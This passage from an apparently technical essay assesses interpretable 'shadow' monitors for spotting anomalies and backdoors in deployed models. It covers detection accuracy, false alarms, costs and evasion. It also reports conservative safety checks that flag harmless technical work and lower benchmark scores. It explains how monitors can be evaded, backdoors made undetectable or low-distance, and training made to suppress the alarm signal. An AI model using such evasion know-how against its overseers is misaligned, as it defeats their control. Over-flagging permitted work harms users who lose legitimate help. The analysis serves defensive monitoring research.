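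The trained classifiers in the comparison also performed surprisingly poorly. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, scored only 54.22 on arithmetic. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, the probe did best on the token embeddings, which the model looks up before it computes anything, so the probes may have learned little beyond which words appear in a step. An equally simple linear classifier using CRV's graph statistics scored 89.5 on arithmetic, so the advantage comes from the statistics rather than a more powerful classifier.

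He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied almost the same method to code in *CodeCircuit*. They used Google's transcoders to trace Gemma 2 2B as it wrote each line of a program. The AUROC was 79.9 for Python, 72.2 for C++ and 68.1 for Java, while the best other methods scored 51.4, 59.1 and 57.5. A classifier trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 53 and 62. These results support both of Meta's main findings, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Zhao also led the Meta study. The paper also doesn't compare the method with a trained probe.

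How the researchers labelled the code raises another doubt. They asked GPT-4o to judge each line and told it that once a line broke the task's requirements, every later line counted as wrong too. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program. The number of active features, one of the classifier's inputs, also increases as the program grows, so the classifier could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising late lines. That might also help explain why the AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines.

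*CodeCircuit* does define a measure that is close to internal divergence:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{total influence of the error nodes}}{\text{total influence of the features}}$$

In the earlier bank example, the ratio is about 0.11 for the ordinary payment and 4 for the one with "QX7". He and colleagues expected a high ratio to indicate fragile reasoning, but they report no result for the ratio alone. They could easily test it with the graphs they already have, and that test would be more informative about the shadow proposal than their main result is.

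### SAE features against plain probes

If readable features improve detection, a classifier that uses them should beat one that uses the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 sets of yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each set, they picked the SAE features that differed most between the two answers and trained a probe on them. The competing methods used Gemma 2 9B's raw activations.

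They picked the method that did best on validation data, as an engineer would, and then measured its accuracy on fresh data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 sets, and average accuracy was slightly lower than when SAE probes were not an option. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one answer was rare, and they did no better than a plain probe when many labels were wrong.

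An earlier report from Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they copied this approach on 60 of the sets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the share fell to 8.7% once the plain probes could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent benefit had come from a weak comparison.

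SAE probes often did worse than plain ones on unfamiliar inputs, where a monitor's performance matters most. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. An operator who read the label "mentions of living rooms" would have had no reason to expect this.

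Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a more safety-relevant task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones hidden inside jailbreaks. They tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak and on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous question. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on these new prompts. A probe on about 20 SAE features fitted the training prompts well but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

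They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. So on unfamiliar prompts, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce contains useful information about harmful intent. This slightly favours monitoring the reconstruction error, but an ordinary divergence score measures only the total size of that error, while a probe can use its pattern.

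These probes learn from labelled examples, so they can't replace a monitor meant to catch unknown anomalies. The studies show only that translating activations into readable features tends to lose useful information. EleutherAI's anomaly detection tests offer similar evidence, since mechanistic features didn't consistently beat plain activations, although SAID's lead on the vision transformer is a partial exception. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

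A fair test of the shadow proposal would compare an interpretable shadow with an opaque one that matches the deployed model equally well on normal inputs. The proposal's main argument is that a shadow with limited capacity will fail to reproduce the deployed model's rare behaviour. A small opaque network also has limited capacity, so that argument is no reason to expect the interpretable shadow to detect anomalies better.

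### What an explanation adds to an alarm

An operator who receives an alarm wants to know why the deployed model gave its answer, and a separate readable shadow can't directly show this. In the bank example, the decision tree's path might show that the tree refused payment B because the payee was new and the amount was above £2,000, but it wouldn't show why the deployed model approved the payment.

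An SAE does describe the deployed model's own activations, but when high reconstruction error triggers the alarm, the SAE's features don't describe the part of the activations that caused it. The explanation is more useful when a rare feature triggers the alarm, as can happen with the energy score of Suresh and colleagues, because the operator can look up that feature's label.

Zhao and colleagues give two examples in which readable features helped find the cause of a mistake. In the first, Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding the other 7 first. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the problem to an unusually active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the right answer, 147.

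The second mistake had the opposite cause. For (-(5+(4*9))), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. After the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41. He et al. report a similar correction in a search program, where suppressing one feature removed a bug that could have made the program run forever.

In these cases, readability gave the researchers a specific idea to test, which a score alone would not have done. But these are individual successes, and the papers don't report how often such attempts fail or whether changing a randomly chosen feature of similar strength would also have altered the answer. An operator would also have to confirm that the original model makes the mistake for the same reason as the replacement model.

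Labels can also mislead reviewers. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If that feature triggered an alarm on a payment to Milan, the reviewer would look for the wrong thing.

There is better evidence that readable features help people find flaws in a dataset. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. They suspect they might never have noticed this with plain probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a set of human and AI-written texts, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find it without an SAE, by running a plain probe on a large body of text and looking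 at where it responded most strongly.

Finding a flaw in a dataset involves slowly investigating many examples, whereas a reviewer at a bank may have a few minutes for one payment. To measure how much explanations help such reviewers, researchers could give them the same alarms with and without explanations and count their correct decisions. Some of the explanations should be plausible but wrong, to see whether reviewers notice. Some related evidence comes from AI agents that investigate other models. According to Barez and colleagues, agents with current tools for reading a model's internals have not clearly done better than agents that only test the model's behaviour.

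### Auditing the shadow itself

A fidelity test can't reveal a backdoor that the shadow has inherited from the deployed model, because the two models still agree. An inspectable shadow would therefore be valuable even if its readable parts didn't improve detection.

If no check in a small decision tree uses the reference field, no string in that field can change the tree's answer. An engineer can confirm this by reading the tree, without knowing which string the attacker chose. The bank could get the same guarantee from an opaque shadow by never giving it the reference field, but it would have to know in advance which fields to leave out. With a tree, an engineer can look for any suspicious check, whatever field it uses. This gets harder as the tree grows, and a tree with thousands of branches may be too large to read in practice.

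Auditing with an SAE depends on its features being real parts of the model's computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

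If the shadow misses rare features, divergence may work better as an anomaly signal, since rare behaviour would then show up as reconstruction error. But missing them is bad for an audit, because a backdoor's trigger is the kind of rare feature an auditor hopes to find.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had found meaningful features, these SAEs should have failed badly.

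| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic labels predict when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs did almost as well on all four tests, so good labels and good reconstruction aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. But some of these SAEs were under fairly mild restrictions. In one version, each feature's direction could move during training as long as its cosine similarity to a random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction that starts out unrelated to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it under that rule, which leaves plenty of room for learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is therefore better evidence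 that the tests are weak than that ordinary SAEs have learned nothing.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that SAEs that behave alike don't necessarily have the same features. An engineer who audits an SAE and later retrains it would have to repeat the audit, even if the new SAE passed the same tests.

The number of features is another obstacle. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million. At one minute each, checking them all would take a person about 285 years of full-time work, so language models would have to write and check most of the labels, and some would be as wrong as the one for Italy. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial analysis like this can create false confidence, because people may declare a model safe after studying some of its circuits when the dangerous behaviour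 lies in others.

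## How many false alarms would it raise, and what would it cost to run?

Anomalies are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are anomalous. Suppose also that its detector flags 5% of normal inputs and catches 73.6% of anomalies, as SAID, the image detector in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did on average with a vision transformer. The detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 74 true ones, so reviewers would have to check about 680 alarms for each anomaly they found.

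If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are anomalous, $c$ the share of anomalies caught and $a$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)a}$$

Catching all 100 anomalies would only raise the share of alarms that are real to 0.20%. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but for half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0074%. That share also depends on how common anomalies are, which an operator rarely knows. If one request in 100 were anomalous, about 13% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

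### Two meanings of "FPR95"

The 73.6% comes from FPR95, a measure that papers define in opposite ways. For SAID, a "positive" is a normal image, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it passes 95% of normal ones. Zhao and colleagues count a mistake as a positive, so their FPR95 is the share of correct reasoning steps that the detector flags when it catches 95% of mistakes.

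The table converts both to the same terms. The last column assumes that one input in 10,000 is anomalous.

| Detector | Published FPR95 | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID, vision transformer, average | 26.4% | 5% | 73.6% | 0.15% |
| SAID, vision transformer, hardest images | 83.8% | 5% | 16.2% | 0.03% |
| SAID, ResNet-50, average | 30.5% | 5% | 69.5% | 0.14% |
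| Zhao and colleagues, arithmetic | 37.1% | 37.1% | 95% | 0.03% |
| Zhao and colleagues, maths word problems | 79.6% | 79.6% | 95% | 0.01% |

These figures don't show which detector is better, because the tasks are different and each row describes only one threshold. At a stricter threshold, the arithmetic detector would catch fewer mistakes but raise far fewer false alarms.

### A fair AUROC with few real alarms

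The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. On the Boolean logic task in the study by Zhao and colleagues, only 0.2% of 126,624 reasoning steps were wrong. Their detector had a fair AUROC of 0.759, but its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) was 0.97%. The AUPR is roughly the share of flagged steps that are wrong, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A dummy classifier that didn't use the evidence scored 0.25%, so the detector was about four times better than guessing, but almost all of its alarms were false.

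In 10,000 steps with 20 mistakes, the threshold that catches 19 of them would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

The two measures can rank detectors differently. When Zhao and colleagues used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) as the classifier, the AUROC fell to 0.617 but the AUPR rose to 4.49%. An operator with time to check only the highest-scoring steps might therefore do better with the random forest. However, the test set contained only about 50 wrong steps, so both AUPR figures are imprecise. The strict labelling also probably removed more wrong steps than correct ones, which makes mistakes look rarer than they are.

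### Long answers

A small mismatch rate adds up over a long answer. Mao and colleagues found that one replacement model chose the same most likely token as the original 98.7% of the time. At that rate, the two would differ an average of about 13 times in a 1,000-token answer, even if the shadow reads the deployed model's text at every step. If mismatches were independent, only about one such answer in half a million would have none, and the shadow would have to match about 99.995% of tokens for 95% of answers to have none.

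An alarm at every mismatch would therefore be useless. The operator could instead flag answers with 25 or more mismatches, which would include about 0.2% of normal answers if mismatches were independent. The real false-positive rate would probably be higher because mismatches cluster, for example in a passage of unusual technical language. An attack that changes three tokens would also be hard to notice among 13 ordinary mismatches.

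KL divergence avoids counting near-ties as disagreements. If the deployed model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39, and the shadow gives them 0.39 and 0.40, the top token differs but the score is only about 0.0003.

One way to combine the token scores is to average them over every run of 16 consecutive tokens and use the highest average. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Anthropic's Claude models with this kind of smoothing, so that a single high-scoring token wouldn't flag a whole answer. The table below applies this method to the earlier example of a 200-token reply, where ordinary tokens score 0.02 and unusual ones 1.41.

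| Unusual tokens | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 16-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.11 |
| 16 in a row | 0.13 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the last column separates an isolated oddity from an unusual passage. That column's measure would miss a backdoor that changes a single important word, such as "approve", so the bank should score that word separately.

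In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice matters. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts mostly around 900,000 tokens long.

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
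| Average of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

Averaging the token scores hid the attacks, while one probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens flagged most of the harmless prompts. The probes also differed in other ways. None measures divergence, but a divergence score would have the same problem on long inputs.

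### Setting the threshold

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* suggests choosing a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of the trusted set. That may be reasonable when anomalies are common, but at a rate of one in 10,000 it produces the 50,000 false alarms above.

A much lower rate needs a large trusted set. Uddin and colleagues use an exact statistical bound to decide when an interpretable model can safely replace a black box, and the same calculation works for false alarms. Suppose the bank sets its threshold at the highest score among $n$ trusted inputs. With 90% confidence, the true false-positive rate is then no higher than the value of $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

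$$(1-\varepsilon)^n=0.10$$

For 300 trusted inputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.76%, which still allows 7,600 false alarms per million requests. Guaranteeing the 0.0074% needed in the earlier example would take about 31,000 trusted inputs. The trusted inputs must be separate from the shadow's training data, because a shadow usually matches the deployed model more closely on examples it was trained on.

This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any distribution of scores, however poor the shadow is. It therefore doesn't show that the monitor catches anything, since a shadow that produced random scores would get the same guarantee.

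The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the trusted and future normal inputs together must not change how likely any particular sequence is. If the bank calibrates in November, a rush of unusual but legitimate purchases in December breaks this assumption. In an extreme example, the Gemini probe went from flagging 1.12% of harmless short prompts to 82.14% of long ones. A change in traffic can also reduce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

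Even if the overall rate holds, some groups may get far more false alarms than others. The last probe in the table flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. At the bank, customers who send money to foreign charities might have payments held repeatedly, while most customers have none held.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. That weighting reflects how rare attacks are, but choosing a threshold this way requires examples of attacks. An operator who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can only set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

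### When the deployed model changes

After an update, the shadow still imitates the old model, so the divergence score may rise on ordinary inputs. The operator could raise the threshold until the number of false alarms returned to normal, but the system would then miss more anomalies. The functional attribution paper also mentions thresholds that adapt to recent scores. These would save work, but they could adjust to a lasting fault in the new model and stop flagging it.

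Retraining the shadow is safer but can be expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 Nvidia H200 chips. Ameisen and colleagues estimated 3,844 chip hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $11,500 per update at a hypothetical $3 an hour. The operator would also have to recalibrate the threshold and repeat any audit. A decision tree would be much cheaper to refit, since that requires only the new model's outputs for past payments.

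The operator may not need to train a new shadow after a small update. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on a base language model can also reconstruct the activations of its chat version well. The operator could test the old shadow on trusted inputs and retrain it only if fidelity had fallen.

### Running the shadow

Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. A shadow's cost depends on how much of the deployed model's computation it can reuse.

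Running a decision tree alongside a neural network adds almost no computation. An SAE uses activations that the deployed model has already computed, but it still has to convert them into features. For an SAE with 65,536 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 0.5 billion arithmetic operations per token. The model uses about 16 billion, so monitoring one layer adds roughly 3% to the computation, and monitoring all 32 would about double it.

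A replacement model takes more compute. The transcoders that Zhao and colleagues built have 131,072 features at each of 32 layers, and computing those features takes about 34 billion operations per token. That is twice as many as the original model needs, and it doesn't include running the attention components or tracing influence between features. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive for practical use. Weight-sparse transformers would need far more compute than that.

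Probes are hard to beat on compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

Small networks trained on tabular data provide similar evidence. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the normal range of each neuron in the deployed model and counts how many neurons fall outside their range on a new input. On 12 datasets, this took about 2 milliseconds per test set, not counting the deployed model's own run. A separate autoencoder took roughly 100 times as long and was slightly less accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.76 against at least 0.79 for RangeAD. A shadow that takes more compute than this check needs to catch more anomalies or give a more useful explanation.

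### The cost of human review

For many shadows, human review would cost more than computation. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 50,000 alarms take about 4,200 hours. If the million requests arrive in one day, the bank would need about 600 reviewers working seven hours each. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would need about six for the same traffic.

Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one may also stop looking carefully. Even if a readable explanation cut the time per alarm to one minute, the 5% detector would need about 120 reviewers.

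### Cheap checks before expensive ones

In a tiered design, a cheap check screens every input, and only suspicious ones go to a more expensive check. *The Alignment Tax* (2026), which uses several detectors to find answers that a language model is unsure about, gives the average cost for $k$ stages:

$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\beta_j$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the share of inputs that stage $j$ passes on. If the first check costs 1 unit, the second costs 100, and 5% of inputs reach the second, the average cost per input is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 101 units if both checks ran on every input.

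Tiers can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the bank sends the 50,000 false alarms and 74 true ones to a second check, which keeps 1% of the normal inputs and 90% of the anomalies. About 500 false alarms and 66 true ones remain, which raises the share of real alarms from 0.15% to about 12%. This assumes the second check does equally well on inputs that the first wrongly flagged. If the same unfamiliar payments trigger both checks, many more false alarms will remain. The second check also can't recover the 26 anomalies that the first one missed, so the first threshold has to be low enough to miss few anomalies.

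In an early two-stage system from Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. On those figures, the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total cost, so making it cheaper was the best way to save more. The main change in a later version, which cut the total cost roughly eightfold, was to replace the first classifier with a probe that passed on 5.5% of traffic. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier caught more attacks than using either alone.

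Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system accepts prompts that score low, flags those that score high, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the system made fewer weighted errors than Gemini alone, although the margins of error overlapped, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

A shadow could serve at either stage. An SAE on one layer might take little enough compute to screen every input, while a replacement model would make more sense as a second check, where its readable features could also help a reviewer. If a 0.1-second detector sent 5% of inputs to functional attribution, which takes 12 seconds, the average would be 0.7 seconds per input.

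### Monitors on deployed language models

AI companies have published figures for monitors on deployed language models. These figures show what false-alarm rates and costs the companies accept, though none of the monitors compares the model with a shadow.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest misuse detection systems. After each response, the system asks Claude to judge whether the conversation was potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. This check costs little because the conversation is already in the model's cache, so the system adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. A separate language model used as a shadow couldn't reuse that cache and would have to process the whole conversation itself.

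| Monitor | Share flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.38% of live traffic | 23% extra computation |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | 0.05% of live traffic | 3.5% of the overhead of their previous-generation system |
| Kramár and colleagues, selected probe | 0.7% of harmless short prompts, 1.23% of long ones | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier |
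| Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment | 1% of normal conversations | A short instruction and a few output tokens |

The first two rows count everything the system flagged, including real attacks, so they aren't exactly false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the system block anything. The Gemini figures come from test sets.

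A higher false-alarm rate is acceptable for self-assessment because it sends conversations for review after the user has received an answer. At a rate of about 1%, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 100 in a million conversations were harmful, it would raise 78 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the priority score matters for deciding which to read first.

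At 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 flags, a hundredth as many as the 5% detector. This rate would probably be hard to match with a shadow. The companies' monitors look for particular harms, such as help with making chemical weapons, and their developers could train or instruct them to detect those harms, whereas a shadow fitted only to normal behaviour also reacts to harmless novelty.

Companies sometimes accept more false alarms when they consider the risk high enough. Claude Fable 5 runs safety checks on every request, and Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes them as "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when these checks were active.

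Sending a flagged request to another model can be less disruptive than refusing it. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Users may still pay for a false alarm, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model responds, though only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

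## Can the signal be evaded?

A fraudster who learns about the bank's shadow model will look for payments that the deployed model approves while the divergence score stays below the threshold. A dishonest supplier can tamper with the deployed model to evade the monitor before the bank receives it. The score can also become unreliable without an attacker, if the model learns during training to keep it low.

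### Outsiders, suppliers and training

An outsider controls only the inputs, so to evade a comparison of outputs they need an input on which both models give the same wrong answer. A faithful shadow can make this easier, because it copies the deployed model's ordinary mistakes. If the bank's model approves nearly every payment described as a tax refund, the decision tree will learn to do the same, and a fake refund will raise no alarm.

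Outsiders can also learn by trial and error, since every held payment reveals something about the monitor. Kaneko (2026) notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that jailbreak writers already get around input filters by producing a new version whenever the filter blocks an old one. Readability is also a risk, because a fraudster who obtains a copy of the tree can see which details its rules ignore.

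A supplier can plant behaviour in the deployed model, and the shadow may inherit it or fail to detect it. For example, an SAE at one layer can't measure what happens in later layers.

Training can have a similar effect even if everyone involved is honest. A developer might penalize high divergence scores, or try ten versions of a model and keep the one with the fewest alarms. Either practice favours models with low scores, whether the scores are low because the model behaves normally or because the shadow misses what it does.

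### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and reverse the decision. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

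$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $n$. In practice, the test does no better than guessing.

The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, any training procedure can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to anyone who can only send inputs to the classifier and see its answers. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

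The second theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It holds even when the test has access to all the weights and the training data, assuming that certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, are hard to solve. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, a simple design with one hidden layer. The attacker needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of an input's $d$ numbers, for any chosen $\varepsilon$ above zero. For an input of 10,000 numbers and $\varepsilon=0.25$, that is about ten numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple ReLU network, based on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. They describe this work as a proof of concept, and it doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way.

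For the bank, the first theorem means that running the deployed model and a shadow on millions of test payments before launch may reveal nothing. But both theorems are about telling whole models apart. Unlike the test $A$, a monitor sees the triggered payment when the attacker sends it, and a shadow without the backdoor could disagree with the deployed model on that payment. The theorems neither rule this out nor show that it would happen. The 2024 result by Christiano and colleagues on general circuits is less encouraging, because their defender also sees the suspect input.

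Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A shadow made by retraining such a network would stay identical to it, backdoor included. In BaDExpert, this would happen to both of the retrained copies. An operator would probably notice, because the copy trained on wrong labels should lose most of its accuracy but wouldn't. A tree trained from scratch avoids the problem.

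### Backdoors planted through training data

Many attackers can only poison the training data, and here the theory is kinder to defenders. Kaneko considers a backdoor with a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, then the attacker's training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs on which it wrongly activates, the defender's version of the rule has an error rate of at most

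$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[\text{trigger}]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[\text{no trigger}]$$

For example, if half of the examples contain triggers, and the backdoor fails on 4% of those and wrongly activates on 2% of the rest, the error rate is at most 3%. If a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

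The result is more useful after an attack than before one, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers. If the bank had identified a few hundred fraudulent payments, it could learn the rule behind them and block new ones. A divergence monitor might help find those first examples. The proof also assumes full access to the model's weights, and it doesn't cover the attackers that Goldwasser and colleagues assume, who edit the weights directly or control other parts of training.

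### Small backdoor distance

A backdoor can also be hard to detect because it changes very little. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, measure this with the backdoor distance. They treat the model's normal task and its backdoor task as two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over pairs of an input $x$ and an answer $y$:

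$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{s}\big(\mathbb E_{P}[s(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{Q}[s(x,y)]\big)$$

The function $s$ gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and the formula uses whichever function separates the two tasks best. A distance of 0 means the tasks are identical, and 1 means they share no pairs. If an inspector sees one pair that is equally likely to come from either task, they can guess which task it came from with an accuracy of at most $(1+d)/2$, which is only 52% at a distance of 0.04.

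Tang and colleagues prove a bound that is directly relevant to comparing outputs. On triggered inputs, let $f_t$ be the probability that the backdoored model gives to the attacker's chosen answer, and let $c_t$ be the probability that a clean model gives to it. Then, for well-trained models and a suitable poisoning rate,

$$\mathbb E[f_t]-\mathbb E[c_t]\le\alpha\kappa$$

Here $\alpha$ is the backdoor distance divided by the share of normal inputs that the backdoor can affect, and $\kappa$ is how many times more common those inputs are than their triggered versions. If the shadow behaves like the clean model, a small distance therefore limits the average behavioural divergence.

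A small divergence can be enough to change a decision. Suppose the shadow gives a triggered payment a 0.45 probability of approval and a 0.55 probability of refusal, while the deployed model gives the reverse. The deployed model then approves a payment that the shadow would refuse, but the KL divergence is only 0.02, the same as for routine payment A.

The same paper proves two related bounds. Under the first, a small distance limits how well a standard statistical test can separate triggered from normal activations. Halving $\alpha$ cuts the largest possible value of the test statistic to a quarter. Under the second, a backdoored model's weights can be very close to a clean model's only if the distance is small. A small distance is therefore necessary for hiding the backdoor in the weights, but not sufficient.

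To test the theory, Tang and colleagues built an attack with a low backdoor distance and compared it with five existing attacks. They ran six detectors on 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored image classifiers. The table shows how often the detectors correctly told clean models from backdoored ones, averaged over four datasets. Guessing would give 50%. The distances come from one of the datasets and are adjusted for the amount of poisoned data, so the maximum is 1.

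| What the two detectors of each kind examine | Simple trigger (distance 0.98) | Activations made to look normal (0.67) | Low-distance attack (0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 98–99% | 78–85% | 53–61% |
| Weights | 98% | 58–64% | 51% |
| Activations | 95–98% | 58–67% | 54–61% |

The low-distance attack still worked on more than 99% of triggered images in the dataset where the researchers measured the distances, so it lost little reliability by avoiding detection. As the middle column shows, researchers have also defeated activation-based detectors by making activations on triggered inputs resemble normal ones.

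A backdoor can differ greatly from the normal task and still escape a particular detector. Another attack, which gives each image its own trigger, had the maximum distance of 1.00, but one of the detectors that examine weights identified only about 51% of models correctly. All six detectors judge whole models rather than single inputs, and none uses an interpretable shadow, so their accuracy figures don't carry over directly to a divergence monitor.

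### How BaDExpert held up

The best stress test of a detector that compares models comes from Xie and colleagues, who tried seven attacks meant to evade their own detector, BaDExpert. On 12 standard attacks, BaDExpert's average AUROC was 0.990.

| Attack | AUROC | Success without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Four that tie the backdoor to the model's normal skills | 0.955–0.996 | 85–99% |
| A weakness that the model learned from normal data, with nothing planted | 0.923 | 99% |
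| A fainter trigger | 0.984 | 52% |
| A trigger tailored to BaDExpert | 0.870 | 74% |

Six of the seven results are good. The tailored attack did the most damage, but it failed on about a quarter of images even before detection. Avoiding the detector apparently made the tailored attack somewhat less reliable, but not the low-distance attack.

An AUROC of 0.870 would be a serious weakness for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms. The tailored attack also targeted only the backdoor expert, and none of the seven attacks targeted the clean-trained copy, which is the model that resembles the proposed shadow. Xie and colleagues describe the field as a "cat-and-mouse game" and say that their detector has no certified guarantee.

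### When training penalizes the signal

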